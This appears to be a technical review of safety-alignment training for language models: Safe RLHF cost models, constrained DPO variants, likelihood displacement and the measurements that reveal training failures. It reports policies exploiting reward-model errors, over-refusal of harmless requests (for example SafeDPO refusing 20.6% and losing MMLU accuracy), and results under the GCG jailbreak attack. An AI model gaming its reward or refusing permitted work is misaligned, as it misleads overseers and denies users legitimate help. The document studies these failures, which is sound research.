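Suppose a reward model's score is helpfulness minus harm. A cautious answer about combining painkillers has a helpfulness of 1 and no harm, so it scores 1. A detailed schedule that exceeds the safe daily dose has a helpfulness of 6 and a harm of 4, so it scores higher, at 2. If the policy learns to present the schedule more clearly, the score rises again, although the dose is the same.

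Single labels have the same weakness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer is more helpful, while a refusal that explains the legal risks is safer. An annotator who can record only one preference has to leave out one of these judgements. Developers can't infer safety from a helpfulness score either. In *BeaverTails* (2023), which labels helpfulness and safety separately, the helpfulness reward had no significant correlation with whether annotators had marked an answer safe.

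### A cost model with a zero point

Most later work starts from Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced. Annotators first mark each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank the two answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The reward model $r_\phi$ learns from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. The cost model $c_\psi$ learns from the harm rankings and the safety marks together. If $y_a$ is the more harmful answer and $y_b$ the less harmful one, its loss is

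$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(c_\psi(x,y_a) - c_\psi(x,y_b)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_a\, c_\psi(x,y_a)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_b\, c_\psi(x,y_b)\big)\big]$$

where $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The terms with $s$ supply the zero point that an ordinary reward model lacks. They push the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below it, so a cost of 2 has the same meaning for a question about insulin as for one about brakes.

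If the cost model is well calibrated, $\sigma(c)$ is the probability that an annotator would mark an answer with cost $c$ unsafe. A cost of 2 corresponds to 88%, a cost of −1 to 27%, and a cost of 0 to 50%. To keep the probability below 1%, a developer must set the limit at about −4.6.

The cost also reflects how readily annotators recognise a harm, and may be a poor measure of its severity. An insult that everyone notices could have a cost of 5, while a fatal drug interaction that few annotators know about could have a cost of −1. A medical developer would need annotators who can recognise such interactions, and probably a separate scale for severity.

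### The price of harm

With both models trained, the developer wants the most helpful policy whose answers are safe. Dai and colleagues began with the requirement that every answer have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning has no easy way to guarantee that for every possible answer. They therefore limited the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_\phi(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c_\psi(x,y)] \le 0$$

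(Safe RLHF also has a constant that tightens or loosens the limit.) The standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a penalty, which gives an expression called the Lagrangian:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y) - \lambda\, c_\psi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of harm, in units of reward. Training alternates between improving the policy on the combined score $r - \lambda c$ and adjusting the price by

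$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,\bar{c}\,)$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average cost of the policy's recent answers and $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the average is above the limit and falls while it is below.

If an unsafe answer has reward 3 and cost 2, and a safe one has reward 1 and cost −1, their combined scores are $3 - 2\lambda$ and $1 + \lambda$. The unsafe answer scores higher at $\lambda = 0.5$, by 2 to 1.5, but the safe answer scores higher at $\lambda = 1$, by 2 to 1. The scores are equal at $\lambda = 2/3$.

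The limit on average cost still permits some unsafe answers. If the policy gives the unsafe answer with probability $p$, its average cost is $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$, which meets the limit whenever $p$ is at most one third. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the multiplier on cost settles at about 0.69, just above 2/3, and the policy gives the unsafe answer one time in three. With the multiplier fixed at 1, it would give that answer about once in 22,000 attempts. Adjusting the multiplier produces the most helpful policy that the limit permits, which here is far from the safest one.

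Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model this way in three rounds, using PPO. Before the later rounds, red-teamers looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the data. Human evaluators judged the final model more helpful and less harmful than the original.

### DPO with a reward model and a cost model

The versions of DPO that follow Safe RLHF keep the combined score and drop PPO. They differ in how many extra models they need:

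| Method | Models besides the final policy | How harm enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained DPO | Reward model and cost model | Relabels pairs by $r - \lambda c$ |
| One-shot dualization | Reward model and cost model, or two DPO-trained policies | Computes $\lambda$ once, then trains on $r - \lambda c$ |
| SACPO | A policy trained for helpfulness | Adds a DPO stage on safety pairs with $\lambda$ fixed |
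| Primal-dual DPO | A policy trained for helpfulness | Adds a similar stage with $\lambda$ fixed or adjusted |
| SafeDPO and BSO | None | Reorder pairs by safety labels and add a margin |

Liu, Sun and Zheng proposed constrained DPO in 2024. As Du, Kong and Srikant describe it in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the developer scores the answers with a reward model $r$ and a cost model $c$. The developer then draws new preference labels from the Bradley-Terry model applied to $r - \lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on cost, and runs ordinary DPO on them.

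The new labels are random draws, so when the two answers' combined scores are close, many labels favour the unsafe answer. In the example above with $\lambda = 1$, the safe answer leads by one point and wins only 73% of the draws. With $\lambda = 4$, it leads by ten points and wins almost all of them.

One-shot dualization, from Huang and colleagues (2024), avoids retraining the policy each time the price changes. It uses the fact that the best achievable value of the Lagrangian for a given $\lambda$ has a closed form, which follows from the partition function in the derivation of DPO:

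$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\Big]$$

This expression involves only the reference model's answers, so a developer can sample them once, score them, find the $\lambda$ that minimises $D$, and train the policy once with that $\lambda$.

A finite sample can make the calculated penalty for harm too low. As with re-ranking old samples, the sample may lack an answer that the reference model rarely gives but the optimal policy would give often. If that answer is also unsafe, the penalty does not account for the main danger.

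### A helpful policy in place of the reward model

A DPO-trained policy already has an implicit reward, so it can take over the reward model's part in the combined score. SACPO, which Wachi and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a policy $\pi_r$ for helpfulness and then realigns it for safety. The optimal policy for the combined score factors into two parts:

$$\pi^*_{r-\lambda c}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}\,e^{-\lambda c/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_r(y \mid x)\, e^{-c/(\beta/\lambda)}$$

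The last expression has the same form as an ordinary DPO optimum, with $-c$ as the reward, $\pi_r$ as the reference model and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. A developer can therefore run DPO on the safety pairs with those substitutions, without a reward model or a cost model.

Primal-dual DPO, the method of Du and colleagues, also begins with a policy trained for helpfulness. Its safety loss looks complicated, but the original reference model cancels out and leaves

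$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_b \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_a \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_a \mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

where $y_b$ is again the safer answer. At a fixed price, this is DPO with the same substitutions as in SACPO. The new element is a loop for finding the price. The developer samples answers from the current policy, asks people several times whether each one is safe, converts the proportions into costs and adjusts $\lambda$.

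Repeated human labelling is expensive, so Du and colleagues did not use it in their experiments. One version fixed $\lambda$ at a whole number from 1 to 4. The other adjusted $\lambda$ using the open cost model from the Safe RLHF project, which brings an explicit model back into the pipeline.

Training for safety after helpfulness can undo the helpfulness gains, and Plaut's agents lost most of theirs this way. SACPO and primal-dual DPO both use this order. They may do better on chat, where a polite refusal often counts as a good answer, than in agents that have to complete a task.

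### Safety labels without a scorer

SafeDPO, from Kim and colleagues, dispenses with extra models altogether. Each pair needs a helpfulness preference and a safe or unsafe label for each answer. Two rules prepare the data:

1. If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them so that the safe answer becomes the chosen one.
2. If both answers are unsafe, drop the pair.

Pairs with two safe answers keep their original order. The policy then trains on

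$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(m_\theta - \Delta\,(s_l - s_w)\big)\big]$$

where $m_\theta$ is the implicit margin and $s$ is now 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. The extra margin $\Delta$ applies only when a safe answer beats an unsafe one. For the earlier pair with an implicit margin of 0.5, setting $\Delta = 5$ raises the update strength from 0.038 to 0.099, nearly the maximum, because the policy still falls well short of the required margin.

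*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives this margin by subtracting a fixed penalty $C$ from the reward of every unsafe answer. Solving for the optimal policy as in DPO then gives the SafeDPO loss with $\Delta = C$. The paper generalises this loss into a family, Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO), whose members differ in how much weight they give to each pair. The preferred version gives more weight to pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser.

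In theory, unsafe answers disappear as the penalty $C$ grows without limit, but a very large penalty makes training unstable. Nguyen and colleagues therefore keep $C$ moderate and use the swap and drop rules to imitate the effect of a larger one. On a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, $C = 30$ worked best of eight values between 5 and 50. Values of 40 and above reduced helpfulness without further improving safety.

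Even 30 is extreme in the preferred loss, because the weighting formula, taken literally, gives a mixed-safety pair about $10^{15}$ times the starting weight of an ordinary pair. The training run used a cap on gradient size, which presumably did much to keep it stable.

The drop rule is more troubling in safety-critical systems. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the order of two unsafe answers is uninformative, since the ideal policy would give neither. But if both answers to a question about paracetamol recommend an overdose, dropping the pair removes the only evidence that these answers are dangerous, and the policy may keep giving them. A developer could have a pharmacist write a safe answer, then pair it with each unsafe one.

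Label-only methods also need a source of labels. Annotators can label a fixed data set once, but iterative DPO produces thousands of new answers to label in every round. At that volume, a cost model or another safety classifier becomes hard to avoid.

### Whether the explicit models improve results

The published comparisons give conflicting results. Du and colleagues trained most of their models from Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF and scored the results with a reward model and a cost model from the Safe RLHF project. On test prompts from the same data set, primal-dual DPO beat SACPO, SafeDPO and PeCAN (a form of one-shot dualization) and roughly matched P-SACPO, a SACPO variant. Beaver-v3, the final Safe RLHF model, beat primal-dual DPO, and GPT-4 also ranked it higher. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, primal-dual DPO beat all its rivals, including Beaver-v3.

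Beaver-v3's lead on PKU-SafeRLHF is weak evidence for using explicit models in a DPO pipeline, because none of the DPO methods compared used both a reward model and a cost model. The comparison left out constrained DPO and used a version of one-shot dualization that replaces the two models with DPO-trained policies. Beaver-v3 was also trained with PPO and had three rounds of fresh labels and red-teaming, and its main scores came from models that its own developers had built.

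GPT-4 was also an imperfect judge. It tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the models it rated safer, possibly because most of the test questions concerned risky subjects. If so, it was partly combining two qualities that separate scores are meant to distinguish.

The closest thing to a direct test of a cost model is the version of primal-dual DPO that uses one to adjust $\lambda$. Du and colleagues report that 20 training steps with this model, starting from the policy trained at $\lambda = 2$, greatly improved the results. Their detailed scores are hard to reconcile with that. Harmlessness here is the average cost with its sign reversed, so higher is better in both columns:

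| Version of primal-dual DPO | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Price fixed at 3 | 10.6 | 0.1 |
| Adjusted price, cost limit 1.4 | 2.5 | −12.3 |
| Adjusted price, cost limit 1.495 | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| Adjusted price, cost limit 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| Adjusted price, cost limit 1.6 | −5.6 | 1.7 |

The fixed penalty gave a safer policy than every adjusted version, and a more helpful one than all but the last. The adjusted versions were also very sensitive to the limit, and raising it from 1.495 to 1.5 changed the helpfulness score by almost six points. At a limit of 1.495, which Du and colleagues chose for their main experiments, the average cost was 3.0 when measured with a different version of the cost model from the one used in training. A policy that meets its limit under one cost model may therefore exceed it under another.

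Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite ranking to Du and colleagues. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 27,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. They scored the answers with the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models and calculated the share with a cost of zero or less. BSO was safer and more helpful than Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO on both models. BSO also ranked first when DeepSeek-V4 judged the Llama model's answers.

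In this comparison, Safe RLHF used the same fixed data as the other methods. The contrast with Beaver-v3 suggests that new answers and red-team prompts may matter more than the cost model, although the two studies also differ in model size and losses. A cost model may be most useful for scoring new answers, which a comparison on fixed data cannot test.

### Safety gained by refusing too much

A low rate of harmful answers can hide a loss of useful ones. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained eight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on PKU-SafeRLHF with several label-based methods. They measured how often malicious prompts succeeded, how often the models refused harmless requests, and how helpful another language model judged their answers to be. Averaged over the eight models, the results were:

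| Method | Malicious prompts that succeeded (four tests) | Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench) | Helpfulness, 1 to 5 (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 41.8% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 20.6% | 3.15 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

Attacks succeeded least often against policies trained with SafeDPO, but partly because some of those policies had become poor at answering any prompt. Gemma 2's accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.3% to 33.2% after SafeDPO. Cherednichenko and Klypa mark some of SafeDPO's safety scores as uninformative for this reason.

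Their own method, Suan, stops pushing hard on a pair once the policy clearly prefers the safe answer. It also adds a penalty on each answer's drift from the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{drift}} = \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \log \cosh\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\rho_\theta(x,y)\big)$$

The drift penalty separates the two earlier cases with equal DPO loss. It is about 1.3 for log-ratios of +2 and −3, and about 2.4 for log-ratios of −1 and −6. It therefore discourages widening the margin by making both answers less likely.

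Suan kept the models helpful, but malicious prompts succeeded nearly twice as often as they did after DPO. A clinic might accept some unnecessary refusals in return for fewer dangerous answers, but an emergency service might not, because refusing to explain how to stop severe bleeding is itself dangerous. A cost model could reflect this danger only if its labels counted such refusals as harmful, but PKU-SafeRLHF labels refusals as safe.

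Cherednichenko and Klypa did not test Safe RLHF or any other method with a cost model, so their results do not show whether such a method would have given a better balance. They also trained small adapters on compressed models, which may explain why SafeDPO did so much worse than in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments.

### What a limit on the average permits

Suppose a policy gives 100 answers. Ninety-nine have a cost of −1, and one, which tells a patient to take a fatal dose, has a cost of +50. The average is

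$$\frac{99 \times (-1) + 50}{100} = -0.49$$

and the policy meets a limit of zero. A tighter limit of −0.5 would catch it, though only just. If the harmless answers became blander and their cost fell to −2, the average would drop to −1.48 and the fatal answer would pass again.

The average cost also depends on the mix of prompts. If three patients in a hundred asked the dangerous question instead of one, the same policy's average cost would be +0.53. A limit that holds on the training prompts may therefore fail in a hospital that sees more high-risk patients.

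*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect safety compensation. One of its experiments began with a policy whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make the policy safer. It already met the limit, so the method did not penalise the remaining unsafe answers.

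Their remedy is to count only the positive part of each cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\max(c(x,y),\,0)\big]$$

A very safe answer can no longer offset a dangerous one. For the 100 answers above, the average positive cost is 0.5, so the policy fails. A policy passes only if every answer has a cost of zero or less. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, this change reduced the number of unsafe answers.

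The new penalty is equivalent to a limit on every answer only if $\lambda$ can grow without bound. At any finite $\lambda$, a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty for some harm. In the earlier example, the unsafe answer scores $3 - 2\lambda$, while the safe one now scores 1 because its negative cost no longer adds to its score. The safe answer therefore scores higher only when $\lambda$ exceeds 1, instead of 2/3 as before. However, $\lambda$ keeps rising as long as any sampled answer is unsafe.

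Constrained DPO could adopt the same idea by ranking pairs with $r - \lambda\max(c,0)$. Peng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, so their results do not show how well this would work.

Other researchers have changed the limit itself, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two examples. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on expected cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD compares the whole distribution of costs, which makes it harder for many harmless answers to offset a few very harmful ones.

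Training alone probably cannot enforce a strict limit on every possible answer, because a language model that samples its words gives almost any text some probability. Developers can come closer by also blocking individual answers before release. A realistic requirement for the trained policy is a maximum rate of dangerous answers, and the target for the Sizewell B shutdown software took this form.

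### What the theorems assume

Some of these methods have proofs that the trained policy will be nearly optimal and will exceed its cost limit only slightly, if at all. The proofs apply to the average cost or to an idealised version of the training, and their assumptions matter more when the policy is used in a hospital than when it is tested on a benchmark.

Du and colleagues assume that at least one policy has an average cost strictly below the limit. This assumption is easy to satisfy, because a model that refuses every harmful request would meet it. They also assume that both kinds of preference follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under these assumptions, their bound on the average cost shrinks as the number of training rounds and human safety checks grows, if the preference data cover the answers the policy gives.

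Coverage is the hardest condition to meet. The proof treats every combination of prompt and answer as a separate item, so what the policy learns about one answer that recommends an overdose does not carry over to the same advice in different words. The bound also grows with the number of possible answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token answers, so the bound is too large to be useful for a real language model. Du and colleagues prove another result for a variant that seeks labels for poorly covered answers. This result does not depend on the original data, but it still depends on the number of possible answers.

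The experiments also omit parts of the method that the proof relies on. The theorem assumes that training considers only a restricted set of policies and that human feedback adjusts the weight on cost. The tested versions drop the restriction and either fix the weight or take the cost from a model.

According to Du and colleagues, the guarantee for one-shot dualization requires the truly optimal policy to satisfy the limit under the learned cost model, which is difficult to check. The guarantee for SACPO weakens as the chosen Lagrange multiplier moves away from the ideal value, and the method has no procedure for finding that value. SafeDPO assumes that every prompt has a safe answer that the reference model could give.

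The BSO proof requires that the policy can represent the optimum and that every possible comparison could appear in the data (full support). The drop rule breaks the second condition by removing all comparisons between unsafe answers. Comparisons of unsafe answers with safe ones could still supply the missing information, but only if the data contain them.

All of these proofs assume accurate labels. Du and colleagues define an answer's true cost through the probability that annotators call it unsafe. If most annotators fail to recognise that a drug combination is lethal, an answer recommending it has a negative true cost by this definition, and a policy that recommends the combination to every patient could satisfy even a limit on the cost of each answer.

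## Training failures and the measurements that reveal them

Training can produce an unsafe policy even when the labels are accurate. DPO can make the chosen answers less likely, or widen the margin between chosen and rejected answers without changing what the policy writes. A policy can also raise its reward by exploiting the reward model's errors. The training loss can fall smoothly in all these cases, so developers need other measurements to detect them.

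### How a chosen answer loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so log-ratios of −2 and −7 give the same loss as the +2 and −3 in the earlier example. With a log-ratio of −2, however, the chosen answer is only about a seventh as likely as it was under the reference model. The lost probability moves to other answers, and the DPO loss does not control which ones. This likelihood displacement is harmless if those answers mean the same as the chosen one, but dangerous if they mean the opposite.

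DPO can dangerously shift probability from the preferred answer to one with the opposite meaning, even when the training data is a single prompt with one-word answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Unintentional Unalignment* by training models on one prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement. They repeated the run with ten different prompts. When the one-billion-parameter OLMo model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and "No" and "Never" gained.

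The cause lies in how a model turns its hidden representation into words. It scores each word $z$ by multiplying the representation by that word's row of weights, $w_z$. A DPO step moves the representation in the direction $w_+ - w_-$, where $w_+$ belongs to the chosen word and $w_-$ to the rejected one. The score of every word therefore changes in proportion to

$$w_z \cdot (w_+ - w_-)$$

Suppose each word has just two weights, one for how negative it is and one for how emphatic. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1.5, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the representation by (−0.5, −1), towards words that are less emphatic and also less negative. If the weights stay fixed, the results are:

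| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score per unit of movement | −0.5 | −1.75 | +0.5 |
| Probability before training | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Probability after two units | 67.7% | 1.0% | 31.3% |
| Probability after four units | 22.7% | 0.03% | 77.3% |

After four units, the odds of "No" over "Never" have risen by a factor of about 148, so the DPO loss has fallen, but the model now answers "Yes" more than three-quarters of the time.

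For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a warning score from the hidden representations. Write $H_w$ for the sum of the representations at each token position of the chosen answer and $H_l$ for the same sum over the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

A high CHES score means that the model represents the chosen and rejected answers similarly, and it predicts more displacement, which is a fall in the chosen answer's probability during training. Researchers trained three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. The chosen answers' log-probabilities fell more in sets with higher scores. Similarity in wording did not predict displacement, so a specialist reading the pairs would probably not find the risky ones.

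### Training on refusals that produced compliance

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two fairly safe models refuse more harmful requests. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, they sampled two answers from the model and had a judge model mark each as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and when both answers were of the same type, an explicit reward model, PairRM, picked the better one. They then trained the models on these pairs with DPO, making this a small hybrid pipeline.

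The models became much less safe. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and it fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training had no competing helpfulness goal that could explain the drop.

The models already refused most of the prompts, so both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. Training on such pairs mostly teaches a model to prefer one wording of a refusal to another. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so a more accurate reward model would probably not have helped. Iterative DPO on an already cautious medical model would produce many such pairs. SafeDPO's preparation rules, which drop pairs of unsafe answers but keep pairs of safe ones, would not remove them.

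No one appears to have published a direct replication of the fall in refusals, but displacement itself is well documented. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven studies that report it, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found it in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Some reports use the term loosely. In *ACPO* (2026), which trained a model on images and text, the chosen answers' implicit reward rose and then fell to about +2, so those answers were still more likely than at the start. The rejected answers' reward fell to −25.

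*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) partly supports the explanation that similar pairs cause displacement. The researchers trained Arabic models on pairs that contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer, which should cause less displacement than pairs of two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on harmful prompts still fell in three of the four models they measured directly, but only by 3 to 7 percentage points, and it rose by 3 points in the fourth. They did not measure the chosen answers' probabilities, so something other than displacement may have caused the falls.

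Displacement can also damage correct reasoning. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics, and notes that math problems have few correct answers. So if DPO lowers the probability of a correct dose calculation, the probability of a wrong one is likely to rise.

### Remedies for displacement

Razin and colleagues used the CHES score as a simple filter. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusals fell again when they kept more. A developer who follows this recipe exactly must discard at least 85% of the data, and could easily lose the few pairs about a rare hazard. Writing new answers is a safer way to get distinct pairs. Razin and colleagues also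 trained on refusals and non-refusals that were collected from other models and labelled by people, and the chosen answers became more likely.

Another common remedy adds the ordinary supervised loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen answer. This also prevented the fall in refusals, but the filter raised refusals further.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, instead penalise changes in the combined probability of the two answers:

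$$\kappa\left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

Here $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\bar\pi$ is the geometric average of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, which stops long answers from dominating. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, both policies had the same DPO loss, although one gave the dangerous answer C 90% of the time. If each answer is one token, the penalty is zero for the safe policy and about $5.3\kappa$ for the dangerous one. The penalty is less reliable at detecting this shift for long answers, because the averages no longer show how much probability has moved to other answers.

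On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalty raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by more than 20% in relative terms and general benchmark scores by more than 9%, but neither figure measures refusals.

Im and colleagues also found that a few tokens cause much of the displacement. Most tokens in the Llama model's answers had log-ratios between −2.5 and +2.5 after DPO, but the lowest in each answer was typically around −10. If 199 tokens of an answer have log-ratios of +0.05 and one has −12, the total is about −2, even though almost every token has become more likely. This may explain why displaced policies often still write well. It also means that an average can hide a serious change, for example if the outlier is the "not" in "do not take with alcohol". Developers should therefore log the lowest token log-ratio as well as the total.

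Maximising the chosen answer's probability would be a mistake. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two related losses. Policies that gave the chosen answers higher probabilities did not reliably win more comparisons, and very high probabilities were associated with worse results. Policies with somewhat lower probabilities gave more varied answers and did better on new prompts. However, higher probabilities were associated with better recall of facts, so the best level for a drug-information service may differ from that for a chatbot.

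Shi and colleagues looked at the ten most likely tokens at each position in an answer to tell useful variety from damage. The entropy of these tokens measures how evenly probability is spread among them. Entropy normally rises as the chosen answers lose probability, because the gap between their tokens and the alternatives narrows. If entropy then starts to fall, other tokens have become more likely than those of the chosen answer. A fall in the ten tokens' combined probability is another bad sign, because the policy is more likely to pick a word that hardly fits.

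### Near-perfect training metrics and unchanged behaviour

A policy can also pass every check for displacement and still behave as it did before DPO. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) report this in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* for a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.72 billion parameters. They tried DPO three times to stop the model from complying with harmful requests, and all three attempts failed. The most informative attempt used the first generation of the model, and the 2026 report repeats that result without rerunning the experiment. Each preference pair contrasted a good refusal with a harmful answer that the model had actually given.

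After 153 training steps with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy ranked almost every training pair correctly. The average margin was 1.03, and the chosen answers had an implicit reward of +0.85. Yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests, and its answers to four of its own training prompts had not changed. (A test with 16 prompts can't rule out a true refusal rate as high as 17%, but that would still be a failure.)

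These numbers are compatible because a policy can rank responses accurately without generating the better ones, just as it could rank Hamiltonian cycles almost perfectly without writing one. A reward of +0.85 means a refusal is about 4,900 times as likely as before, but if it was rare enough at the start, it will still almost never appear.

Menezes and colleagues also point to how training computes the margin. It scores each token of a stored answer as if the policy had already written the tokens before it. Training can therefore raise the probability of everything that follows "I can't help with that" while hardly changing the chance that the model starts with those words. When the model writes its own answer, the first few words largely determine whether it refuses.

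The remedy that worked was supervised training on a mix of refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests, and general data. A second-generation model trained this way refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. More generally, a developer has to sample and grade complete answers during training. An explicit reward or cost model can do much of this grading, but a DPO margin on stored answers cannot replace it.

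### Larger margins and less safety

Margins can mislead even when they do change behaviour, because the pairs that are easiest to fit may teach the least. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute this to an imbalance between the two answers in a pair. They estimate how strongly the model associates each answer with its prompt by using mutual information:

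$$I(x,y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x)$$

The first term is the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt, and the second is its average uncertainty with the prompt. Zhao and colleagues call the result the model's comprehension of the answer, although it measures only how much the prompt reduces that uncertainty.

One experiment split 20,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs into a balanced half, where the two answers differed little in mutual information, and an imbalanced half, where they differed more. DPO produced larger margins on the imbalanced half, but the resulting policies were less safe. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, training on the balanced half gave a safety score 1.3 points higher on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and 4 points higher on XSTest's harmful prompts. These gaps are small, so the experiment is stronger evidence that a larger margin can accompany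 worse safety than that imbalance is a major cause of worse safety.

Their method, Balanced DPO (B-DPO), gives the two answers different weights:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta a_w\, \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta a_l\, \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad a_w = \frac{2 I_l^{k}}{I_w^{k} + I_l^{k}}, \quad a_l = \frac{2 I_w^{k}}{I_w^{k} + I_l^{k}}$$

Here $I_w$ is the mutual information of the chosen answer, $I_l$ is that of the rejected answer, and $k$ is 1.5. If the chosen answer has twice the mutual information of the rejected one, the chosen answer's weight is 0.52 and the rejected answer's is 1.48. The update then acts more strongly on the answer that the model associates less closely with the prompt. Another factor keeps the overall strength of the update the same as in DPO.

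DPO's derivation relies on $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancelling when one reward is subtracted from the other. B-DPO gives the two rewards unequal weights, so the term does not cancel, and B-DPO is no longer guaranteed to have the same optimum as RLHF.

In tests it did well. These are the shares of harmful requests that the models handled safely, first as plain requests and then under GCG, an attack that appends a specially optimised string of text:

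| Model | Test | Before | DPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | Plain requests | 80.5% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | GCG attack | 97.4% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Plain requests | 47.1% | 70.3% | 73.5% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | GCG attack | 77.0% | 65.3% | 81.8% |
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | Plain requests | 67.5% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
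| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | GCG attack | 75.4% | 90.5% | 90.9% |

Ordinary DPO made Qwen2 and Mistral safer on plain requests but easier to attack with GCG. A developer who tested only plain requests would have missed the increased vulnerability. Zhao and colleagues used only the harmful prompts from XSTest and don't report how often models trained with B-DPO refused harmless requests, so some of B-DPO's gain may come from refusing too much.

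### Exploiting a reward model's errors

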